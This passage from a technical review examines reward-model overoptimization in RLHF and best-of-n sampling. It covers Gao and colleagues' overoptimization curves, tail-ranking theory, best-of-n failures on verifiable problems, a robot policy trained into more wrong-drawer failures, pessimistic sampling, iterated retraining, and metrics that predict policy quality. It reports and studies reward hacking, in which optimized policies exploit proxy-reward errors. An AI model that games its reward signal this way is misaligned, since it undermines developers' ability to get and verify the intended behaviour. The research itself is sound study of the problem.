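Razin and colleagues tested this with four publicly available reward models and several starting policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B produced the largest gain in true reward for Pythia-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B for a version of Llama-3.2-1B the researchers fine-tuned, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Some leads were small. For Pythia-1B, the best two reward models produced gains of 0.176 and 0.173, and when the researchers repeated the test on their fine-tuned Llama with GRPO, all four produced gains between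 0.27 and 0.29.

High spread alone did not ensure a large gain in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest spread for all three of these policies but the lowest accuracy on their responses. With Pythia-1B, its own scores rose by 0.474, more than any other model's, but the true reward rose by only 0.108, the smallest gain of the four.

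## Errors among the highest-scored responses

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both move probability towards the responses that the reward model scores highest. An error in scoring one of these responses can therefore change what the user sees, while an error on a low-scored response has little effect because the optimizer mostly discards it anyway. However, the highest-scored responses are not always the best, and some may be bad, so the importance of these errors does not necessarily mean that preference learning should concentrate on the best responses.

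### How the true reward rises and falls

In 2022 Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to measure what a proxy's errors cost as optimization continues. They tracked the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward first rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

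Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly overoptimization erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero gain at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy.

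Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold reward, but collecting four times as many raised it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

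Random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The expected true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in the proxy is real. This kind of noise makes the real gain smaller but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

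The same experiments also give some support for average accuracy as a goal. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons do about equally well in best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they reached that loss through model size or data. The loss is an average over ordinary pairs, so lowering it can also reduce errors among the highest-scored responses.

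### When the reward model misorders the best responses

Gao and colleagues' curves do not show which of the proxy's errors cause the damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, address this with a function $f$ that turns a response's true reward into its proxy reward. They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes a policy's average reward equal to its win rate. They also assume that the proxy rewards have the same even spread. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, now the strength of the KL penalty, and the optimal policy's win rate is a weighted average of true rewards:

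$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) \propto e^{u/\beta}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of a response with proxy reward $u$, and the weights $w(u)$ add up to 1. The exponential gives high scores most of the weight. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that scores 1 counts 148 times as much as one that scores 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues compare a perfect proxy with proxies that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses. The table applies their formula to several such errors. The four KL divergences roughly equal those of best-of-n sampling with n = 4, 9, 19 and 49.

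| Error in the proxy | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate at KL 0.65 | At KL 1.30 | At KL 2.00 | At KL 2.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Worst tenth reversed | 99% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Best tenth reversed | 99% | 80% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Best half reversed | 75% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| All reversed except the best 40% | 64% | 77% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| All reversed except the best tenth | 19% | 49% | 64% | 84% | 97% |
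| Worst hundredth moved to the top | 98% | 77% | 81% | 78% | 60% |

Reversing the order of the worst tenth of responses has no visible effect on the win rate, while reversing the best tenth lowers it by six points at the largest KL divergence. Pairwise accuracy is 99% in both cases. A proxy that orders only the best tenth correctly gets 19% of pairs right but comes within a point of the optimum at a KL divergence of 2.91. This is Zhang and colleagues' main evidence that accuracy among the best responses is what matters. They also find that a proxy needs to order only about the best 40% correctly to come close to the optimum across the full range of divergences.

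The benefit of ordering the best responses correctly depends on how far the policy moves from its starting point. At a divergence of 0.65, the proxy that orders only the best tenth correctly produces a policy with a win rate of 49%, slightly worse than no training. A developer who optimizes lightly therefore still needs a proxy that gets much of the ranking right.

Reversing the ranking of the best tenth of responses also does limited harm. Even the worst response in that tenth beats 90% of the starting policy's responses, so even the strongest optimization leaves the win rate at 90% or higher. The win rate falls much further only if the errors extend further down the ranking. For example, reversing the best half eventually returns it to its starting value of 50% as optimization strengthens.

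The assumptions leave out a common type of error, in which a reward model scores one of two equally good responses higher, perhaps because it is longer or more confident. This cannot happen in the theorem because the proxy reward depends only on the true reward. The theorem also assumes that true rewards are evenly spread, which makes win rate the measure of success, so it does not account for rare responses that are far better or far worse than the rest.

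Excellent responses are hard to rank. Zhang and colleagues scored responses with rubrics written from the prompt alone. With ties counted as errors, the scores agreed with a GPT-4.1 judge on 66% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one.

### Two meanings of "the top"

The proxy in the last row of the table satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions but makes a different kind of error. It gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses and orders the rest correctly, like the earlier ranking of 100 responses with the worst one first. The win rate rises to 81%, falls to 60% at a divergence of 2.91, and approaches 1% under unlimited optimization. Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall, which occurs here even though the proxy always ranks excellent responses above merely good ones.

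"The top" can mean the responses that are truly best or those that the reward model scores highest. Zhang and colleagues write about the truly best responses, but the weight in their formula depends on the reward model's score. A bad response with a high score therefore gets as much weight as an excellent response with the same score. The distinction doesn't matter for their two types of error, because reversing the order of the best tenth doesn't let any other response into it.

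Some errors in choosing a response lose much more true reward than others. Among responses A to E, choosing B instead of A loses 0.1, while choosing E loses 1.0. Labels that help a reward model tell A from B may do nothing to stop it from overrating E.

A reward model that identifies the best response in a labelled list can still overrate other responses in this way. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above everything else. A list of five contains a flawed response only 0.5% of the time, so top-choice accuracy could be as high as 99.5%. But best-of-1,000 sampling draws at least one flawed response 63% of the time, and selects one whenever it does. Ranking the whole list would not reveal the problem either, since only 0.2% of pairs contain a flawed response. Both objectives depend on which responses people label, and a small sample from the starting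 policy will contain few of the responses that strong optimization finds.

### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

On problems with checkable answers, researchers can directly observe incorrect responses receiving the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scored correct response and the highest-scored incorrect one. Best-of-n succeeds only if the correct response scores higher.

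For n = 2, the result depends on pairwise accuracy. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is correct, and let $a$ be the chance that a correct response outscores an incorrect one. The chance of success is then

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a = p + p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

The second sample therefore helps whenever $a$ is above 50%. For large n, the average scores matter less, because the winner comes from the upper tail of one of the two distributions. If scores follow normal distributions, the highest of n scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A group with a lower mean but a wider spread will eventually produce the highest score. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover:

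$$n^{\star} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for correct and wrong responses. The formula applies when correct responses have the higher mean and wrong ones the wider spread.

Suppose two reward models both score correct responses 1 point higher than incorrect ones on average, and the scores of correct responses have a standard deviation of 1. In the first model, the scores of incorrect responses have a standard deviation of 1.4, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 72% and a crossover at about n = 23. In the second, that standard deviation is 1.2, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 74% and a crossover at about n = 270,000. The models perform almost the same on pairs. If 30% of responses are correct, they raise accuracy to 39% and 40% at n = 2. But the first model starts to fail at a sample size that developers commonly use, while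 the second may never fail in practice.

In the first case, a high score is good evidence of correctness only up to a point. If incorrect responses score 0 on average and half of all responses are correct, a response that scores between 0.2 and 3.9 is more likely to be right than wrong, but one that scores above 3.9 is more likely to be wrong.

The crossover is only a rough guide to the best n. It leaves out the proportion of correct responses, and it is very sensitive to the standard deviations. In the second case, estimating a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.2 would lower the crossover from 270,000 to about 3,000.

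Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses per pair. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and six reward models scored the responses. Correct responses had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher average score but incorrect responses had the wider spread of scores, which is the condition for eventual failure.

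Even so, average accuracy over all problems kept rising up to n = 8,192. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. On the subset that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy rose slightly to 16% at n = 256 and then fell to 5%. The condition for eventual failure is common, but the crossover often lies beyond any sample size a developer would use. The normal distribution also describes some scores poorly. On one set of mathematics problems, one reward model's scores for incorrect responses passed a test of normality only about 5% of the time.

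Yano and colleagues use the theory to stop sampling early without knowing which responses are correct. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses, and stop once n passes the estimated crossover. For four of the six reward models, this saved 21% to 32% of a planned 8,192 samples with little or no loss in overall accuracy. For one of the four, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.0%.

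### Failures that score above average

A bad response can become more common without outscoring the good ones. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulated robot trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of each attempt. The robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer.

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this average combines two kinds of failure. Most failed attempts achieved little and got low scores, so successes outscored them more than 90% of the time. Successes outscored attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the average.

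Training raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but also raised the wrong-drawer failure rate from 14% to 25%. When the simulator itself reported whether the task was complete, training raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. A developer who checked only Robometer's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

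Exponential weighting explains why both outcomes grew. For an outcome $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the effect of slightly stronger optimization is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r]$$

Near the starting policy, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so training favoured both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Under strong optimization, the result depends on the highest-scored attempts. In a more restricted setup, a policy trained with GRPO concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviours, wrong-drawer failures became the dominant outcome, and the success rate fell.

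The averages should include only attempts that can replace one another. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube and chose between two cubes by their position. Stacking the wrong cube therefore replaced stacking the right one, so the relevant comparison was between the average scores of those two outcomes. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

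The rule's predictions held in all nine of the paper's studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's own signal. The evidence covers only two simulated tasks and one set of hardware trials, but the formula applies to any policy that exponential weighting describes.

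These results weaken the case for attending only to the best responses. Under light optimization, a reward model that orders successes correctly can still do harm if it scores one type of failure well above the rest. If that failure is rare, pairwise accuracy can stay high despite the error. Luo and colleagues propose labeling the starting policy's failures by type and checking each type's average score before training.

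### Coverage and pessimism

Some errors will remain after any check, so it helps to know how much harm they can do. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) begins with the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses, written $\varepsilon^2$. This is close to the standard for calibrated utilities, but it measures errors in the scores themselves rather than in the differences between them.

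The other quantity they need is coverage, which measures how often the starting policy produces the responses one hopes to select. For a target policy $\pi^\star$ it is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A larger $C$ means worse coverage. If the target is a single response that the starting policy produces 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can bring the regret below $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C = 100$ and a typical error $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, this bound is 0.125. A reward model that is accurate on average for common responses may still misjudge rare ones, so finding excellent but rare responses requires a more accurate model.

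Best-of-n sampling falls short of this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

provided n is large enough relative to $C$. The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times more likely, and so can multiply the average squared error by up to n. In the last row of the earlier table, where the worst 1% of responses get the highest scores, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1. At n = 100 the second term reaches 1, the full range of the rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing. Best-of-100 would in fact select one of those bad responses 63% of the time.

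Even with the ideal n, the regret of best-of-n can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves order $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Developers also cannot easily determine the ideal n, especially since it varies by prompt.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method that follows a principle called pessimism, which means distrusting high scores where the evidence for them is weak. They replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a rare response becomes common. The optimal policy is then

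$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's weight now grows in proportion to its score above $\lambda$, not exponentially. Suppose the policy produces one bad response once in 10,000 samples, the reward model scores it 1, and every other response scores 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty would let its probability rise to 69%. The chi-squared penalty would hold it to 0.11%.

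A drawback is that the method treats a rare excellent response like a rare error, because the score does not distinguish them. To apply the method without changing the policy's parameters, a developer samples n responses, uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$, and accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, regret has an upper bound that does not get worse as n grows. A well-chosen $\beta$ gives regret of the best possible order.

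In experiments, the pessimistic method's advantage depended on the reward model. Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, on school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With ArmoRM, the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The pessimistic method used the best $\beta$ for each test, so these results may overstate its performance. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks graded only as right or wrong also suit best-of-n unusually well.

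### Retraining on fresh responses

Pessimism limits the damage from overrated responses but leaves the reward model unchanged. IDRL instead keeps collecting labels as the policy changes and retrains the reward model. A bad response that was too rare to appear in the first comparisons may become common after optimization, and even an ordinary sample of the new policy's responses would then include it.

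Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model for each of $k$ equal rounds of optimization. If the rounds cover the same total distance $d$ as a single round, the final gold reward should be higher by $\beta d \log k$, which is $1.39\,\beta d$ for four rounds. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

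In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million, which is very small by current standards.

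The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, mostly in the first three. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. None of the methods the researchers used eliminated overoptimization completely.

Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, partly because this used more data. But proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Both rounds used the same amount of data, so the improvement came from which responses the gold model labelled. Wolf and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss throughout, which gives no extra weight to the best response in a list.

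New labels did not reliably repair a policy that had already exploited an earlier reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy with the improved reward model was the most reliable approach.

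## Does top-choice accuracy predict policy quality better than pairwise accuracy?

Best-of-n sampling with a large n depends mostly on the top of the proxy's ranking, while light optimization depends on much of the ranking. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle which metric a developer should trust. To compare metrics experimentally, researchers score a set of reward models with several metrics, optimize a policy against each model, and check which metric best predicts the policies' true reward.

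Two studies seem to disagree. In one, top-choice and pairwise measures predicted the outcome equally well. In the other, which used mathematics problems, strict tests predicted overoptimization better than averages over pairs did, but were worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Much of the disagreement comes from the statistics the studies use.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

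Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, for a total of 90 gold-proxy pairs. They optimized the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by best-of-1,280 sampling and by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. The prompts came from RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses.

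To measure the outcome, they divided the gain from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the gold model raises the average from 2 to 6 and the proxy raises it to 5, the ratio is 0.75. A negative ratio means the proxy made the policy worse. Wen and colleagues use the ratio as an estimate of regret, although higher values are better.

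Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench's own responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The researchers also scored the policy from the most accurate proxy by its rank among the nine, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while choosing a proxy at random would average 0.31.

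They then sampled five responses per prompt and compared several metrics. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the outcome.

| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-five (rescaled simple regret) | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal of the chosen response's true rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
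| Pearson's correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

The first two metrics depend only on which response the reward model ranks first, while the next three depend on the order of the whole list. Neither group clearly predicts the outcome better. Without ties, Kendall's tau is a rescaling of pairwise accuracy, so the two would have identical correlations with the outcome if computed on the same responses. Their reported correlations differ by 0.009 for best-of-n and 0.015 for PPO, presumably because of ties or different samples of responses. The gaps between best-of-five and these two measures are about the same size, so they could be due to chance.

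### Why the metrics tie

The way Wen and colleagues made the reward models may explain the tie. Every label they flipped in a less noisy training set was also flipped in the noisier ones, so the sets with 10% and 25% of labels flipped disagreed on only 15% of labels. The ten models therefore differed mainly in how much label noise they were trained on. More noise worsens both the choice of the best response and the ranking of the rest, so any reasonable metric mostly measures the difference in noise between two models.

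The earlier model of a proxy with independent, normally distributed noise makes the point exact. In that model, pairwise accuracy $a$ determines what share of any gain in the proxy is real:

$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

A pairwise accuracy of 75% means that half of each gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% means that 90% is. The noise level that determines pairwise accuracy also determines top-choice accuracy on a list of any given length. In this model, either metric can be calculated from the other, so neither can predict policy quality better.

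Wen and colleagues found that real optimization departed from this model. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. The noise in a learned reward model depends on the response, and neither type of accuracy in the table measures that dependence.

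Metrics also predict policy quality less well when the reward models are close in quality. Wen and colleagues trained another set of reward models on different portions of the data, and a third set using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The correlation between accuracy and best-of-n results was much lower in the set trained on different data, and the researchers suggest this is because its models were so similar. A developer choosing between two nearly finished versions of one reward model has the same problem.

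Increasing the number of responses per prompt improved predictions more than changing the metric did. With the total number of responses fixed, Wen and colleagues generally got better predictions from longer lists on fewer prompts. They then fixed the number of comparisons instead, using simulated labellers who sorted each list by comparing pairs and made Bradley-Terry errors. Under this limit, sorting longer lists leaves fewer comparisons for other prompts. Longer lists still improved predictions of best-of-n results, though the benefit soon shrank, and they gave no significant benefit for PPO.

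### Which pairs predict the outcome

Wen and colleagues also sorted the responses to each prompt by gold reward, divided them into bins, and built test sets by pairing responses from particular bins. Best-of-n results correlated most with accuracy on pairs of a middling response and a poor one, and PPO results with accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked response and a middling one.

The researchers attribute the difference to the strength of optimization. PPO moved the policy towards responses with higher gold rewards, so the proxy's accuracy on good responses mattered more. But best-of-1,280 is also strong optimization. By the usual formulas, it has a KL divergence of about 6.2, and the chosen response scores above 99.9% of the policy's responses on average. Errors among the highest-scored responses should therefore matter a great deal there too.

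Another possible explanation is that some pairs are too hard to be informative. If all ten reward models are close to guessing on pairs of excellent responses, their accuracies on those pairs will differ mainly by chance and predict little about policy quality, however much those pairs matter. Pairs of a middling and a poor response may separate good reward models from bad ones more reliably, even if the policy's quality doesn't depend on ranking those pairs correctly.

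The most useful pairs did not consist of two top responses in either case. This fits the distinction between failing to separate excellent responses from good ones and ranking worse responses at the top. For PPO, it was useful to know whether the reward model ranked middling responses below good ones, which a metric restricted to the two best responses would miss.

The PPO correlations are not very stable. Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a further experiment with the same reward models. Without a penalty, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. That gap is about eight times the gap between best-of-five and Kendall's tau. With a moderate penalty, accuracy was better at ordering the reward models, as the correlation rose to 0.67, but worse at identifying the best one, as the reciprocal-rank score for choosing the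 most accurate proxy fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

### Calibration error

Calibration error was the only metric that clearly failed, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. But the test was unfair to calibrated utilities, so this result doesn't show that the sizes of the gaps between scores are unimportant. Wen and colleagues grouped pairs by the gap between the proxy's scores and compared the proxy's accuracy in each group with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for that gap. The gold model's labels had no noise, so a proxy that copied the gold scores exactly would order every pair correctly. The Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 1 is 73%, so this perfect proxy would have a calibration error of 27 percentage points on those pairs.

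Calibration error also depends on the unit of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n sampling. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the gaps between scores but doesn't depend on their unit, and it predicted the outcome as well as the ranking metrics did. The experiment suggests that this version of calibration error measures the gaps poorly, not that accurate gaps are useless.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* found a closer relationship on RewardBench 2, where reward models with a low calibration error for the best of four responses also tended to have high accuracy. The correlation was strongest with the overall score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper suggests that small mistakes in mathematics can ruin a whole answer, so a model's confidence is a weaker sign of correctness. Calibration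 and accuracy are both properties of the reward models, and the paper leaves the effect on trained policies to future work.

### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because the true reward can simply be whether the final answer is correct. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used this to build the RewardMATH benchmark. Each problem comes with one correct solution and nine wrong ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one above all nine. Scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while scores on RewardBench's mathematics problems correlated only weakly. According to *AceMath* (2024), reward models scored above 95% on the RewardBench problems, but most scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

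However, RewardMATH changed two things at once. RewardBench compares a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. RewardMATH uses only solutions written by language models, and it includes more wrong ones. The better predictions could have come from either change.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by comparing 16 test designs in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They used 14 public reward models, five of which score each step of a solution. The policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems.

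Instead of starting with the final policies, they measured each reward model's degree of overoptimization, $\gamma$. For each problem, the policy generated 1,024 solutions. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to the true reward as n increased, and then computed

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the starting policy, $f$ is the gain when the true reward selects the solution, and $g$ is the gain when the reward model selects it. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true reward, and a $\gamma$ of 1 means roughly no gain. Despite its name, $\gamma$ also penalises a reward model whose curve rises slowly and never falls.

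Kim and colleagues report $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a straight line through the test scores explains. For the mathematics policy and the general-purpose policy respectively, it was:

| Test design | Mathematics policy | General-purpose policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution against one from GPT-4 (RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Machine-written solution against one wrong solution | 0.82 | 0.60 |
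| Against nine wrong solutions, averaging the comparisons | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Against nine wrong solutions, all of which must score lower | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Changing the solutions made by far the largest difference. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407. A small reward model from OpenAssistant preferred the human solutions to GPT-4's wrong ones 95% of the time. When Kim and colleagues replaced the human solutions with the rewritten ones, this fell to 20%. The model had apparently been giving higher scores to shorter solutions. It scored only 7% on the strict test with nine wrong solutions, where random guessing scores 10%.

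The last two rows use the same nine comparisons and differ only in how the comparisons are combined. Adding eight more wrong solutions raised $r^2$ by 0.03 or 0.04 when the test averaged the comparisons. Requiring the correct solution to beat all nine wrong ones raised $r^2$ by a further 0.09 for one policy and 0.16 for the other.

This advantage arises partly because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n sampling, which succeeds when a correct solution outscores every wrong one. The strict test checks nearly the same thing on a shorter list. In mathematics, every failure is also serious, because any solution that wrongly wins is incorrect.

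Variety among the solutions also mattered. When Kim and colleagues tested one correct solution against three versions of one wrong solution, each in a different style, $r^2$ was 0.21 for the mathematics policy. With three wrong solutions from various models, it was 0.92. Wen and colleagues found that drawing responses from the policy itself did not consistently help. The two findings are compatible because responses can be varied without coming from the policy.

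### The reversal under reinforcement learning

The test that best predicted $\gamma$ did not best predict PPO results. To pass it, a reward model had to score each of three correct solutions above each of three wrong ones. For the mathematics policy, the test's $r^2$ was 0.94 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO results. Averaging the nine comparisons between correct and wrong solutions gave 0.89 with $\gamma$ and 0.83 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues explain that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a strictly correct ranking. They warn against designing benchmarks solely to match $\gamma$, and used the averaged score when they extended their tests to code and safety.

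The scores they publish for each reward model suggest a simpler explanation. The next table gives $r^2$ and Spearman's correlation, calculated from those scores, for the tests with three correct and three wrong solutions.

| Outcome | $r^2$, strict | $r^2$, averaged | Spearman, strict | Spearman, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, mathematics policy | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Best-of-64, general-purpose policy | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
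| PPO, mathematics policy | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PPO, general-purpose policy | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The strict test predicts policy quality better for best-of-n, and the averaged test predicts it better for PPO, when measured by $r^2$. The two tests are equally good for both when measured by Spearman's correlation. They rank the 14 reward models in the same order except for three swaps between neighbours, so a developer would choose the same reward model with either test.

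The two tests differ in how they space the reward models. The best three score 39%, 34% and 31% on the strict test, but 80%, 79% and 76% on the averaged one. Best-of-64 results are also widely spaced at the top, at 56%, 53% and 46% for the mathematics policy, so a straight line fits the strict scores better. PPO results are close together, so a straight line fits the averaged scores better. Because $r^2$ measures how well a straight line fits, it is higher when a test matches the spacing of the policy results as well as their order.

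This removes most of the conflict with Wen and colleagues, who used Spearman's correlation and found no difference. Spacing can still help a developer who wants to know how much a better reward model will improve the policy, but not one who only wants to choose the best reward model.

The PPO results are also weak evidence for preferring one test over the other. They cover ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other, and the final accuracies range only from about 25% to 30%. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so some of the models' ranking may be due to chance. Best-of-64 accuracies range from 26% to 56%, differences large enough that almost any sensible test could predict them.

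Neither study included reward models that were unusually good at identifying the best response but poor at ranking the others, or the reverse. Among reward models trained in ordinary ways, the two abilities seem to improve together. The choice of metric would matter more for a reward model trained specifically to identify the best response, because that training could improve one ability without the other.

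### Weak predictions in 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used reinforcement learning on general prompts to train four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They used ArmoRM as the true reward. They measured top-choice accuracy, which counts a reward model as correct only when it scores the preferred response above all the others in its list. The Spearman correlation between this accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found that their top-choice benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n results.

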